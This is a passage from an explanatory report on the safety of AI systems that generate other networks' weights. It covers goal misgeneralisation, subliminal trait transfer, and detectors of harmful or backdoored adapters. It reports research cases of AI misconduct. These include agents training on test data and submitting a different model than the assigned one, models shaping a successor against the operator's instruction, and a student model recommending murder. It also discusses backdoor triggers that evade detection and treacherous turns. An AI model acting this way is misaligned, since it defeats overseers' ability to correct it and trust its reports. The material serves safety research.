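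The starting weights can also influence a policy's goals long after training on its own reward begins. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents to reach one object each in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which gave 96 more agents. Finally, they had every agent choose between two objects, using 276 pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second object lacked. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents formed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature.

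These agents were not produced by a generator, and each stage of their training lasted three million steps. But a generator could have the same effect as the first stage. If it produces a policy that already heads for crosses, rewarding that policy for reaching red crosses might do little to make it prefer red.

### When the evaluator is wrong

GoGePo fits the first arrangement only approximately. Faccio and colleagues write down the expected return of the generated policy as an objective, but the generator learns from the evaluator's prediction of that return. The gap between a policy's true return and the command therefore has two parts:

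J(θ) − c = [J(θ) − V(θ)] + [V(θ) − c]

J(θ) is the policy's true expected return and V(θ) is the evaluator's prediction of it. Training the generator shrinks only the gap between the commanded return and V(θ). If the command is 300 and the evaluator predicts 300 for a policy that earns 200, the generator's loss is zero even though the policy falls 100 points short of the command.

Running the new policies helps correct the evaluator, but a more capable generator could still find more policies that the evaluator misjudges. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a policy plans with a learned reward model that is consistently biased, better planning can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

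Because GoGePo's evaluator sees only a policy's actions in 200 probing states, nothing in the generator's loss directly constrains the policy's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one policy heads for a building's exit and another heads for green tiles. Green tiles usually lead to the exit, so the two policies act differently in only a fraction p of states. If an evaluator drew 200 probing states at random, the chance that none of them would tell the policies apart is

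(1 − p)²⁰⁰

| Share of states where the policies differ | Chance that 200 random probes all miss the difference | Random probes needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 90 |
| 1% | 13% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 4,603 |

GoGePo learns its probing states, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Learned probes could do much better than random ones, but only if the difference between the policies affects the recorded returns. If every exit in the training buildings is surrounded by green tiles, both policies get the same return, and even a perfect evaluator would give them the same score.

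A few good probing states can nevertheless capture much of a policy's behaviour. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) studied the same kind of evaluator without a generator. The researchers took three learned probing states for Swimmer, recorded what an excellent policy did in each, and trained a new network to give just those three responses. It scored 355, compared with 364 for the original. In another experiment, they trained an evaluator on randomly initialised digit classifiers that were at most 12% accurate. They then froze the evaluator and adjusted a new classifier to raise the score the evaluator predicted for it. The new classifier reached about 65% accuracy, so the evaluator could guide real improvement well beyond its training examples.

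The same paper compares the evaluator to a teacher who learns which questions to ask and how to mark the answers, and the policy to a student who changes its answers to get a better mark. A policy can therefore learn to answer the probes well without learning the task. Neither this paper nor the one on GoGePo reports a policy that fooled its evaluator like this, but their tasks have no rare states that separate two plausible goals, so it is hard to tell good answers to the probes from good performance. The 2022 paper warns that different policies may need different probing states.

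### Commands outside the training range

GoGePo trains its generator only on returns already achieved. Faccio and colleagues write that the generator "cannot be trusted" with commands for much higher returns, so GoGePo sets the commanded return only slightly above the best so far.

The closest direct evidence comes from ordinary policies that take the desired return as an extra input. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two designs on recordings of a simulated walking robot, then asked for higher returns than the recordings contained. When most of the recordings were poor, a simple network followed the command up to roughly the best recorded return, but its performance fell sharply when asked for more. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, did not show this drop.

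Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was reliable because it received the command as a separate item and could ignore it. They tested this by merging the command with the observation, and the transformer's performance then also fell when the command was too high. Its original reliability therefore came from ignoring the command, which was good for performance but not for control. GoGePo's structure looks more like the fragile designs, because it joins the command to each slice embedding before its shared network processes them, but this comparison is an inference and not a test result.

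They also found a remedy, which was to raise the commands attached to the best recordings during training while still teaching the network to act as the recordings did. The network then responded to excessive commands with behaviour close to the best already known. This change, combined with giving good recordings more weight, improved the simple network's scores by 18%. Similar training could perhaps teach a policy generator to answer an excessive command with the best policy it can reliably produce.

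High commands are also risky when luck affects the return. Suppose one policy always earns 10 points, while another earns 100 points one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. A method that imitates whatever led to a return of 100 will choose the second policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such methods may "count on luck". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that they favour actions with a chance of a very high return over actions with a high average.

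GoGePo is less exposed to this problem because its evaluator is trained with a squared-error loss, which pushes its predictions toward the average return of similar policies. But GoGePo bases its next command on the best single return so far. After one lucky run of 100 points, the next command would be for 120 points, even if no known policy averaged more than 10.

### One error in many policies

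As with a shared decoder, one mistake in a generator's weights can affect every policy it produces. Because of one such mistake, the hypernetwork trained only on the 3-metre mark generates policies that stop the cart 40 centimetres short of the 7-metre mark, one metre short of the 13-metre mark and two metres short of the 23-metre mark.

This limits how much extra policies can protect against a fault. Suppose training goes wrong 5% of the time, whether it produces a single policy or a generator, and a faulty generator makes only faulty policies. Ten policies would all be faulty about once in ten trillion attempts (0.05¹⁰) if they were trained independently, but once in twenty if they came from one generator. The average number of faulty policies is the same in both cases, but a majority vote among the ten would help only if their faults were independent.

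The calculation exaggerates the difference, because separately trained policies often learn from the same cases and make the same mistakes. Langosco and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points and found that their agents learned the same wrong goals. Policies from one generator can also vary in useful ways. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that one hypernetwork produced diverse classifiers, and that combining several could improve their response to adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes). There seems to be no published measurement of how often policies from one generator share a wrong objective.

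### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. This can happen even if the reward is exactly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor substitute for the intended one. In the report's example of misspecification, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A GoGePo policy that exploits its evaluator would be closer to misspecification, because the score is wrong.

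Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on simple video games with a correct reward, then changed one thing about the levels:

| Game and reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
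| Maze, reach the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, reach the yellow line | Yellow line only | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected every key before opening the last chests |

The agents kept their skills. In CoinRun, for example, the agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles. Counting coins can hide the problem, because some coins lie on the way to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not go out of its way for a coin.

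Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, the policy must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid environment, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when it went to the place where the goal used to be, and a 6.7% probability when a policy got stuck after its starting point changed. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a policy can meet it without being a mesa-optimiser.

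The CoinRun agent learned with the help of a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. GoGePo's generator also learns from the predictions of another network, its evaluator, so correcting the evaluator might not be enough to correct the generated policies.

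### How rare can the revealing cases be?

More varied training can prevent this failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. But in two of the three grid games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

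They also proved that training can leave a policy with the wrong goal when few training levels distinguish that goal from the right one. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only a fraction α of the levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α in average return. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average may therefore stop at that policy if α is no larger than ε.

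They propose training on the levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return, a gap called regret. A program called an adversary searches for these levels and keeps presenting them. If a cart policy always goes to the 3-metre mark, requests for the 7-metre mark would produce high regret, so the adversary would present them much more often. A generator could be trained the same way, with the adversary choosing its conditioning inputs.

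In one of the games, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels were revealing. The most flexible adversary, when given the exact best return for each level, worked well at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. Without that information it was less dependable, and in the keys-and-chests game it did worse than standard training. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and an adversary that can find or create revealing ones.

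Predicting which wrong goal an agent will learn is harder. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent favoured colour over shape, but Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, suggest that reward may sometimes select one of a model's existing behaviours without changing the behaviours themselves. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of policies:

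π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and wᵢ is the probability of using policy πᵢ. They proved that if training can change only the weights wᵢ, it drives the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward to zero. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, those that start with larger weights gain on the others. When several goals earn the same reward in training, a small difference in starting weight may therefore determine which one prevails.

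To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on B questions it fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from their labels. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. The researchers built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. The failure could matter for a generator that mostly reproduces a library of policies, because rewarding the generator on one kind of task might only change which policies it produces most often.

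### Have researchers tested generated policies?

All these demonstrations used networks trained in the ordinary way. No published experiment appears to test generated policies for goal misgeneralisation. *Hyper-Universal Policy Approximation* (2022) comes fairly close, because it generated navigation policies for maps and goals that were absent from training. Some worked, but others got the layout of the map wrong, so that an agent starting anywhere in certain rooms could never reach the goal. This looks like a loss of ability, since there is no sign that the failed policies competently steered the agent somewhere else. The paper suggests that a few episodes of reinforcement learning might repair them.

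A direct test would have to vary the request and the environment separately. For example, researchers could train a generator on CoinRun levels where the coin is usually at the end, with requests for policies that go to either the coin or the end of the level. They could then move the coin and compare the policies generated for the two requests. If both policies ran to the end, the generator would probably not be using the request. If the policies went to different places in levels with familiar scenery, but the coin policy ran past the coin when the scenery changed, the generator would have used the request to build a policy that recognised the coin by the wrong features.

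## Can unwanted traits pass from a generator or its inputs into the network it creates?

One language model can pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait. Nobody appears to have tested whether a generator can pass on a trait by outputting weights directly. A trait could reach a generated network by three routes, for which the evidence differs greatly: the generator's training data, the conditioning input, or the generator itself, if it is a capable model with preferences about what it builds.

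### Traits in the generator's training data

Generators like G.pt learn from finished networks. *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022) presents this as an advantage, because large collections of trained models may exist even where their training data are inaccessible. In those cases, however, nobody can search the original data to find out what else the models learned. The copying that Zeng and colleagues found would probably carry over a checkpoint's unwanted traits along with its useful ones, though they did not track any particular trait. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) showed that attackers can also poison adapters through their training data without harming normal performance.

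A hypernetwork has no checkpoints to copy, but traits can still enter through the examples that define its training loss. For language models, those examples often come from another model. For example, LatentSkill's hypernetwork learned from runs by o3. If o3 had an obvious bad habit in those runs, an engineer could find it by reading them. Subliminal learning can transmit a trait even when reading the examples would reveal no sign of it.

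### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*, describes the main experiment:

1. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl.
2. The teacher generated data consisting only of numbers, with no references to its favourite.
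3. The researchers trained a student on the numbers. The student was another copy of GPT-4.1, without the prompt.
4. They asked the student questions that gave it a chance to name a favourite.

The student mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, and the student still gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed any numbers with negative associations. When a user complained about her husband, one student recommended murdering him, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

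Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that he thinks accidents of this kind are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical result helps to explain why. Suppose both networks start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about JΔ, and the student's first gradient step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

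Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A positive overlap means that the student's weights move in broadly the same direction as the teacher's did. The overlap is never negative, whatever the training inputs are about, and it is positive if the two networks give different outputs for any of those inputs.

In the cart example, suppose the teacher and student both start with w = 0 and b = 0, and training changes the teacher's weights to w = −1 and b = 3. The student then copies the teacher only at position 10, where the teacher moves the cart by −7 metres and the student by 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the student's first step changes w and b in proportion to −70 and −7. The overlap with the teacher's change is (−70 × −1) + (−7 × 3) = 49, the square of the 7-metre difference. The overlap is positive, so the student's step agrees overall with the teacher's change, even though b moves away from the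 teacher's value.

This guarantee covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the gradient alignment lasts. The teacher and student were small networks, each with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

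In 78% of steps, the student's updates were aligned with the direction that would improve digit recognition, but the alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs about as well as before. A milder remedy, reducing the alignment early in training, still left accuracy at 49%.

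### How robust is the effect?

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour toward a trait when added to its internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers creates a similar vector in the student. Undoing the student's change along that one direction removed over half of the trait. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

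Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical about how much the effect matters. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt, but in 12.9% without it. Blank and colleagues also saw traits transfer only with low-rank training, and only with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

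The effect is not an artifact of low-rank adapters in every version, since Kitkana and Arora's digit network used none. Even where it is, that offers little reassurance here, because most generators for language models output low-rank adapters.

Traits fade as they pass from one network to the next, but too slowly to offer much protection. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, then used that student's numbers to train the next, for ten generations. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same model. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, losing about a tenth of its value with each generation after the first. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These averages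 come from three chains, two of them chosen because many of the teacher's outputs passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

When Vo and colleagues removed the prompt used in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted toward the trait on every test prompt. A subagent that appears free of a trait in one setting may therefore express it in another.

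Traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, a teacher steered to cheat at chess produced only numbers, and students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. A behaviour that appeared only under a particular condition also transferred, though weakly. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen but do not estimate how often it does.

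The trait a student acquires sometimes differs from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. For the two traits tested, the shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the thing in question. Testing only for the original trait could miss these changes.

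### From training text to generated weights

In all these experiments, the student learned by gradient descent on the teacher's outputs. A trained generator outputs weights, and the new network need not train on anything, so neither the theorem nor the experiments directly apply. A generator could pass on one of its own traits only if that trait affected the weights it outputs and those weights produced the same trait in the new network.

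GoGePo's generator doesn't obviously meet the first condition, because it only outputs policies and has no trait such as a favourite animal. A language model that writes weights could meet it, but the second condition is harder to meet. Astra wrote a small Breakout network whose design was so different from its own that there is no reason for a direction in Astra's activations to mean anything in the new network. A model that edits a copy of itself is a much better candidate because the two share internal directions.

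Subliminal learning could also happen earlier, while a hypernetwork is training. Doc-to-LoRA's training closely resembles the owl experiment because the teacher and student are the same frozen model, the teacher with a prompt and the student with an adapter. The student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and this kind of matching strengthened transfer in several of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. If the teacher had an unrelated preference throughout this training, the hypernetwork might learn to put it into every adapter.

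The one-step guarantee doesn't extend to this case because the student's gradient passes through the generator. Suppose the student cart gets its weights from the earlier hypernetwork, with w = φ₁, b = φ₂c + φ₃ and c = 3. For the same error at position 10, b changes ten times as much as before, since φ₂ and φ₃ both affect it. The changes to w and b are proportional to −70 and −70, so their overlap with the teacher's change is 70 − 210 = −140. The student's output at position 10 gets closer to the teacher's, but its weights move in broadly the opposite direction to the teacher's change.

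Transfer could still happen without the guarantee. Ordinary low-rank training also changes the weights indirectly, through the matrices B and A, yet language models show the effect most clearly under that kind of training. Researchers could test for transfer by giving the teacher an irrelevant preference while a hypernetwork trains, removing every reference to that preference from the training answers, and checking whether it appears in adapters generated for new documents. If it does, the next step would be to repeat the test with a teacher from a different model family. LatentSkill's combination of o3 and Qwen3-8B should be safer than a shared model, but Vo and colleagues cite a study in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language.

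### When a message becomes a weight change

An unwanted trait can also be explicit in the conditioning input. If a company's handbook tells staff to recommend its own products, an adapter generated from the handbook might make an agent do so even when the user wants impartial advice. Document-to-adapter systems already store facts from their inputs, and Charakorn and colleagues found that a bland sentence could change answers to unrelated questions. But nobody seems to have measured how often a generator preserves a hidden or unwanted instruction.

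If the handbook stays in the prompt, an overseer can see exactly what the agent has read. The software can delete a sentence and run the agent again, or ask another model to check the text for suspicious instructions. The agent can also treat the handbook as a source that might be wrong. After the generator converts the handbook into an adapter, no passage in the adapter corresponds to the sales instruction. The overseer can still read the handbook, but can't read from the adapter which parts of it were carried over or what the generator added.

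TFLOW removes even the original text. Bao and colleagues bypass language partly because hidden states may contain information that is hard to put into words. This makes the channel useful but also hard to supervise.

A sender's stray preference would probably be present in the input to TFLOW's generator, since Blank and colleagues found that a prompted preference shows up in hidden states as a consistent direction. It is unknown whether the preference would reach the receiver. Training rewards the generator for helping the receiver predict correct answers, so the generator should learn to discard preferences that cause mistakes, but training puts less pressure on it to discard those that don't.

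Keeping messages in plain language would not fully solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and automated judges and keyword filters checked the paraphrases for signs of the teacher's preference. Two of five traits still transferred strongly to students trained on the paraphrases, two transferred weakly, and one had no significant effect. The paper could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning. An overseer can catch an explicit instruction in readable text, but may miss a signal that has an effect only through training.

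### Do capable models pass on their own goals?

A language model that trains or edits another network could deliberately shape that network's goals. No research paper appears to document a model secretly doing this during an ordinary development task, though a few experiments come close.

AI Village, a project in which AI agents from several companies work together, asked GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune their own leader. *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents wanted little more than a tool for delegating work. They first chose a model too small for the job. After the organisers stepped in, the agents trained a copy of Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples of the desired style, which another Kimi had written following their instructions. The new leader gave brisk orders, often in capitals. The other agents spent 20 hours building a dashboard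 under its direction and did not vote it out.

This was one informal run, and the organisers had invited the agents to choose the leader's values. These agents didn't use an obvious opportunity to create a leader with ambitious goals, but the run provides little evidence about what they would do if their own goals conflicted with their instructions.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studied such a conflict in scenarios where a model could influence how its successor was built. Models without special training left the successor to the operator in 96% of cases and made it a continuation of themselves in 4%. Versions that had learned to identify with something a successor could inherit made it their continuation more often, against the operator's instruction. They did so 48% of the time when they identified with their model family, 44% when they identified with a goal, and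 43% when they identified with their preferences.

The researchers trained these self-concepts into the models, so the high figures don't apply to ordinary models. But the results do suggest that changing a model's self-concept can affect what it builds, even if nobody has trained it to build successors in a particular way.

Agents that train other models have also cheated on their assignments. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents try to improve a base model's score on a test. On a test of software tool use, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained models on the evaluation data. This may have been carelessness, because the dataset was labelled "train" and the agent often failed to notice that it contained the test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers re-audited their results after finding other violations, including agents that submitted an existing instruction-tuned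 model instead of the one they were supposed to train.

An agent that replaces one model with another also brings in whatever the new model learned before, and a high test score won't reveal the difference. None of this is evidence that the agents were trying to give the resulting models particular goals.

The same problem can arise when a model edits its own weights. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction can carry much of a preference. Qwen3.5-27B could therefore weaken one of its own dispositions with the direction-removing edit that Fan and colleagues supplied, either intentionally or while fixing something else. A test of mathematics alone might not reveal the change.

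## Can a generated network be checked or corrected before it acts?

Engineers can partly check a generated network before it acts by running it on test cases or examining its weights for signs of how it will behave. They can also use a second generated network to limit or change its behaviour. Each approach has worked in experiments, though mostly on conventionally trained networks, and none guarantees good behaviour in untested cases.

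### Programs that print 1 and then 0

In the version of *Embedded Agency* on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant use a puzzle to show how little a clean test record can prove. Someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The problem would be easy if they could understand the code. But suppose they can't, as with most trained networks, and can only run the program and watch what it prints.

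Let W_p be the time at which program p first prints 0, or infinity if it never does. There are only finitely many programs of length L, so one of those that eventually print 0 must hold out the longest. Its time is

BB(L) = the largest finite W_p among programs of length L

This is a form of the Busy Beaver function. A program of length L that has printed 1 for longer than BB(L) will never print 0, so a long enough test would show whether the program ever prints 0.

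However, BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If a computer could calculate a time at least as long as BB(L) for every L, it could run any program for that long and find out whether the program ever prints 0. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. So in the worst case, nobody can work out how long the test needs to be.

Short programs are somewhat safer because they have less room for a hard-coded exception, but "print 1 for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, then print 0" is short and would pass any test people could run. The average wait before a program of length L changes its behavior also outgrows every computable function. Even if all but one of these programs changed immediately, the average would be BB(L) divided by the number of programs, and that number grows only exponentially. One extreme program can dominate an average, though, so the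 average is a poor guide to a typical program. The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that most programs that behave well for a long time will later misbehave.

A fast program could still be unsafe. It would have little time to plan a betrayal, but merely waiting takes little computation at each step, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a slightly longer program can wait far longer.

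The program in the puzzle has no motive, but a deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser might wait until training ends before it fails, which Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Developers could rehearse the end of training many times, so that the system couldn't distinguish the real deployment from a rehearsal. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly, because machine learning usually improves average performance, and one well-timed failure barely affects an average. The developers also can't tell the system which moments matter most, since the method relies on it not knowing when deployment is real.

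### What this means for a small network

A small network of fixed size is much more limited than an arbitrary program. GoGePo's policies have no memory, so they can't count steps and then change their behaviour unless their observations include something like a clock. They can only misbehave in response to particular observations.

Two tests are enough to determine the cart's policy, because the tester knows that it has the form wx + b. If the policy moves the cart 2 metres at position 1 and −2 metres at position 5, the weights must be w = −1 and b = 3, and the tester can work out what it will do at every other position. Larger networks have no such shortcut. Ten sensor readings of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to test.

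If its input never changes, a network with n bits of memory can wait at most 2ⁿ steps before doing something new, because by then it must have returned to an earlier state and started repeating itself. The tester can therefore calculate a sufficient test length, unlike in the puzzle. But a memory of 256 numbers at 16 bits each gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps, which is far too many to run. A generated language-model agent that can write files is closer to the original puzzle, because the files extend its memory.

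Ordinary testing can still provide weaker assurance. If a policy completes 3,000 independent runs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000. This holds only if the policy later faces the same mix of situations as in the tests. Testing a policy on probing states like those in GoGePo's policy fingerprints could be faster, but would still leave its behavior in other states untested.

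### Reading an adapter without running it

The puzzle assumes that nobody can read the code, but several groups are trying to make network weights easier to read. Most of their work concerns low-rank adapters, which people often share without saying how they trained them.

An adapter's weights are ambiguous because many pairs of matrices give the same product. In the simplest case, B = 2 and A = 3 make the same change to the model as B = 6 and A = 1. More generally,

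BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

for any invertible r by r matrix G. A detector that reads A and B directly may therefore treat two identical adapters as different. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, rewrite each adapter in a standard form:

BA = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each term links an input direction, v_k, to an output direction, u_k, with strength σ_k. Every pair of matrices with the same product gives the same list of terms, apart from arbitrary signs and the choice of directions when strengths are equal. A transformer turns the list into an embedding, from which a classifier can predict the adapter's properties.

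The researchers tested this on adapters they held back from training. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adapter with some attribute above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the adapters learned from | W2T | Best detector reading A and B directly |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces with certain features | 0.896 | 0.607 |
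| Photographs of birds with certain traits | 0.737 | 0.504 |
| Text expressing certain emotions | 0.613 | 0.518 |

An earlier method that also accounts for the ambiguity did almost as well on faces, scoring 0.895. W2T was much better at predicting how accurately an adapted language model would answer science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But all those adapters were trained on the same task with different settings.

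Its performance on unfamiliar adapters was mixed. A detector trained on adapters for one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 0.892 on adapters for the closely related version 1.5. Han and colleagues also used the version that predicted science scores to find adapters for four other language tasks. It did better than a direct comparison of the weights on three of them, but worse on school mathematics. None of these attributes is about safety, and the researchers warn against treating such tools as a final judgement of a model's intent or safety.

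### Signs of harmful training

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a language model with three billion weights and tried to detect harmful training from their weight changes. Ten were healthy adapters trained to imitate good answers. Most of the harmful ones came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Paul reversed the pairs, so that one group of adapters learned to favour harmful answers and another unhelpful ones. His detector used the size of each layer's weight change, how that change was spread over different directions, and how closely the directions matched those of the healthy adapters.

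The detector separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly and also told the two DPO groups apart, but the tests were tiny, with 11 adapters in the first and five in the second. In the first test, the healthy adapters were trained with a different method from the altered ones, so the result may partly show that the detector can recognise DPO. The second test doesn't have this problem because both groups were trained using DPO with the same settings.

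Adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the detector's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Paul notes that the correlation mostly reflects the gap between healthy and altered adapters, not finer differences in severity.

A larger study used a simpler measure. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced TRACE, which compares a model's weight change with changes whose causes are known. For each base model, the researchers trained reference copies to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the harmful copies' weight changes to get μ_C, and the other two groups' changes to get μ_N. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that best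 fit

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

where ΔW is the unknown model's weight change. The harm score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, for example, the score is 0.25. This does not mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, but the score does rise with their share. Across 760 models with known mixtures, built from four base models, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was at least 0.986 for each base model.

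The researchers also trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE usually told them apart, so it was not just detecting that a model had seen harmful text. The table compares its AUROC with that of Paul's features and of a crude measure, the overall size of the weight change:

| Test | TRACE | Paul's features | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
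| Same data sources and settings as the references | 0.911 | 0.640 | 0.709 |
| Same prompts, trained to comply or refuse | 0.988 | 0.681 | 0.744 |
| Harmful examples from another dataset | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.643 |
| Independently collected data | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.704 |

Paul's features did worse than the crude measure in every test. Bao and colleagues adapted his method themselves, so the comparison is not independent. But all their models came from supervised fine-tuning, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the training method.

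TRACE failed to detect models trained to give toxic answers when a trigger, a certain nonsense word, appeared in the prompt. These models gave toxic answers at least 99.7% of the time with the word and at most 0.5% of the time without it. TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, so it usually ranked a poisoned model as safer than a clean one. Adding 24 reference models with the same kind of trigger for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.721, but the result ranged from 0.563 to 0.990 depending on the base model. TRACE therefore works well on new examples of the kinds of harm in its references, but far less well on other kinds.

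### Would the detectors work on generated weights?

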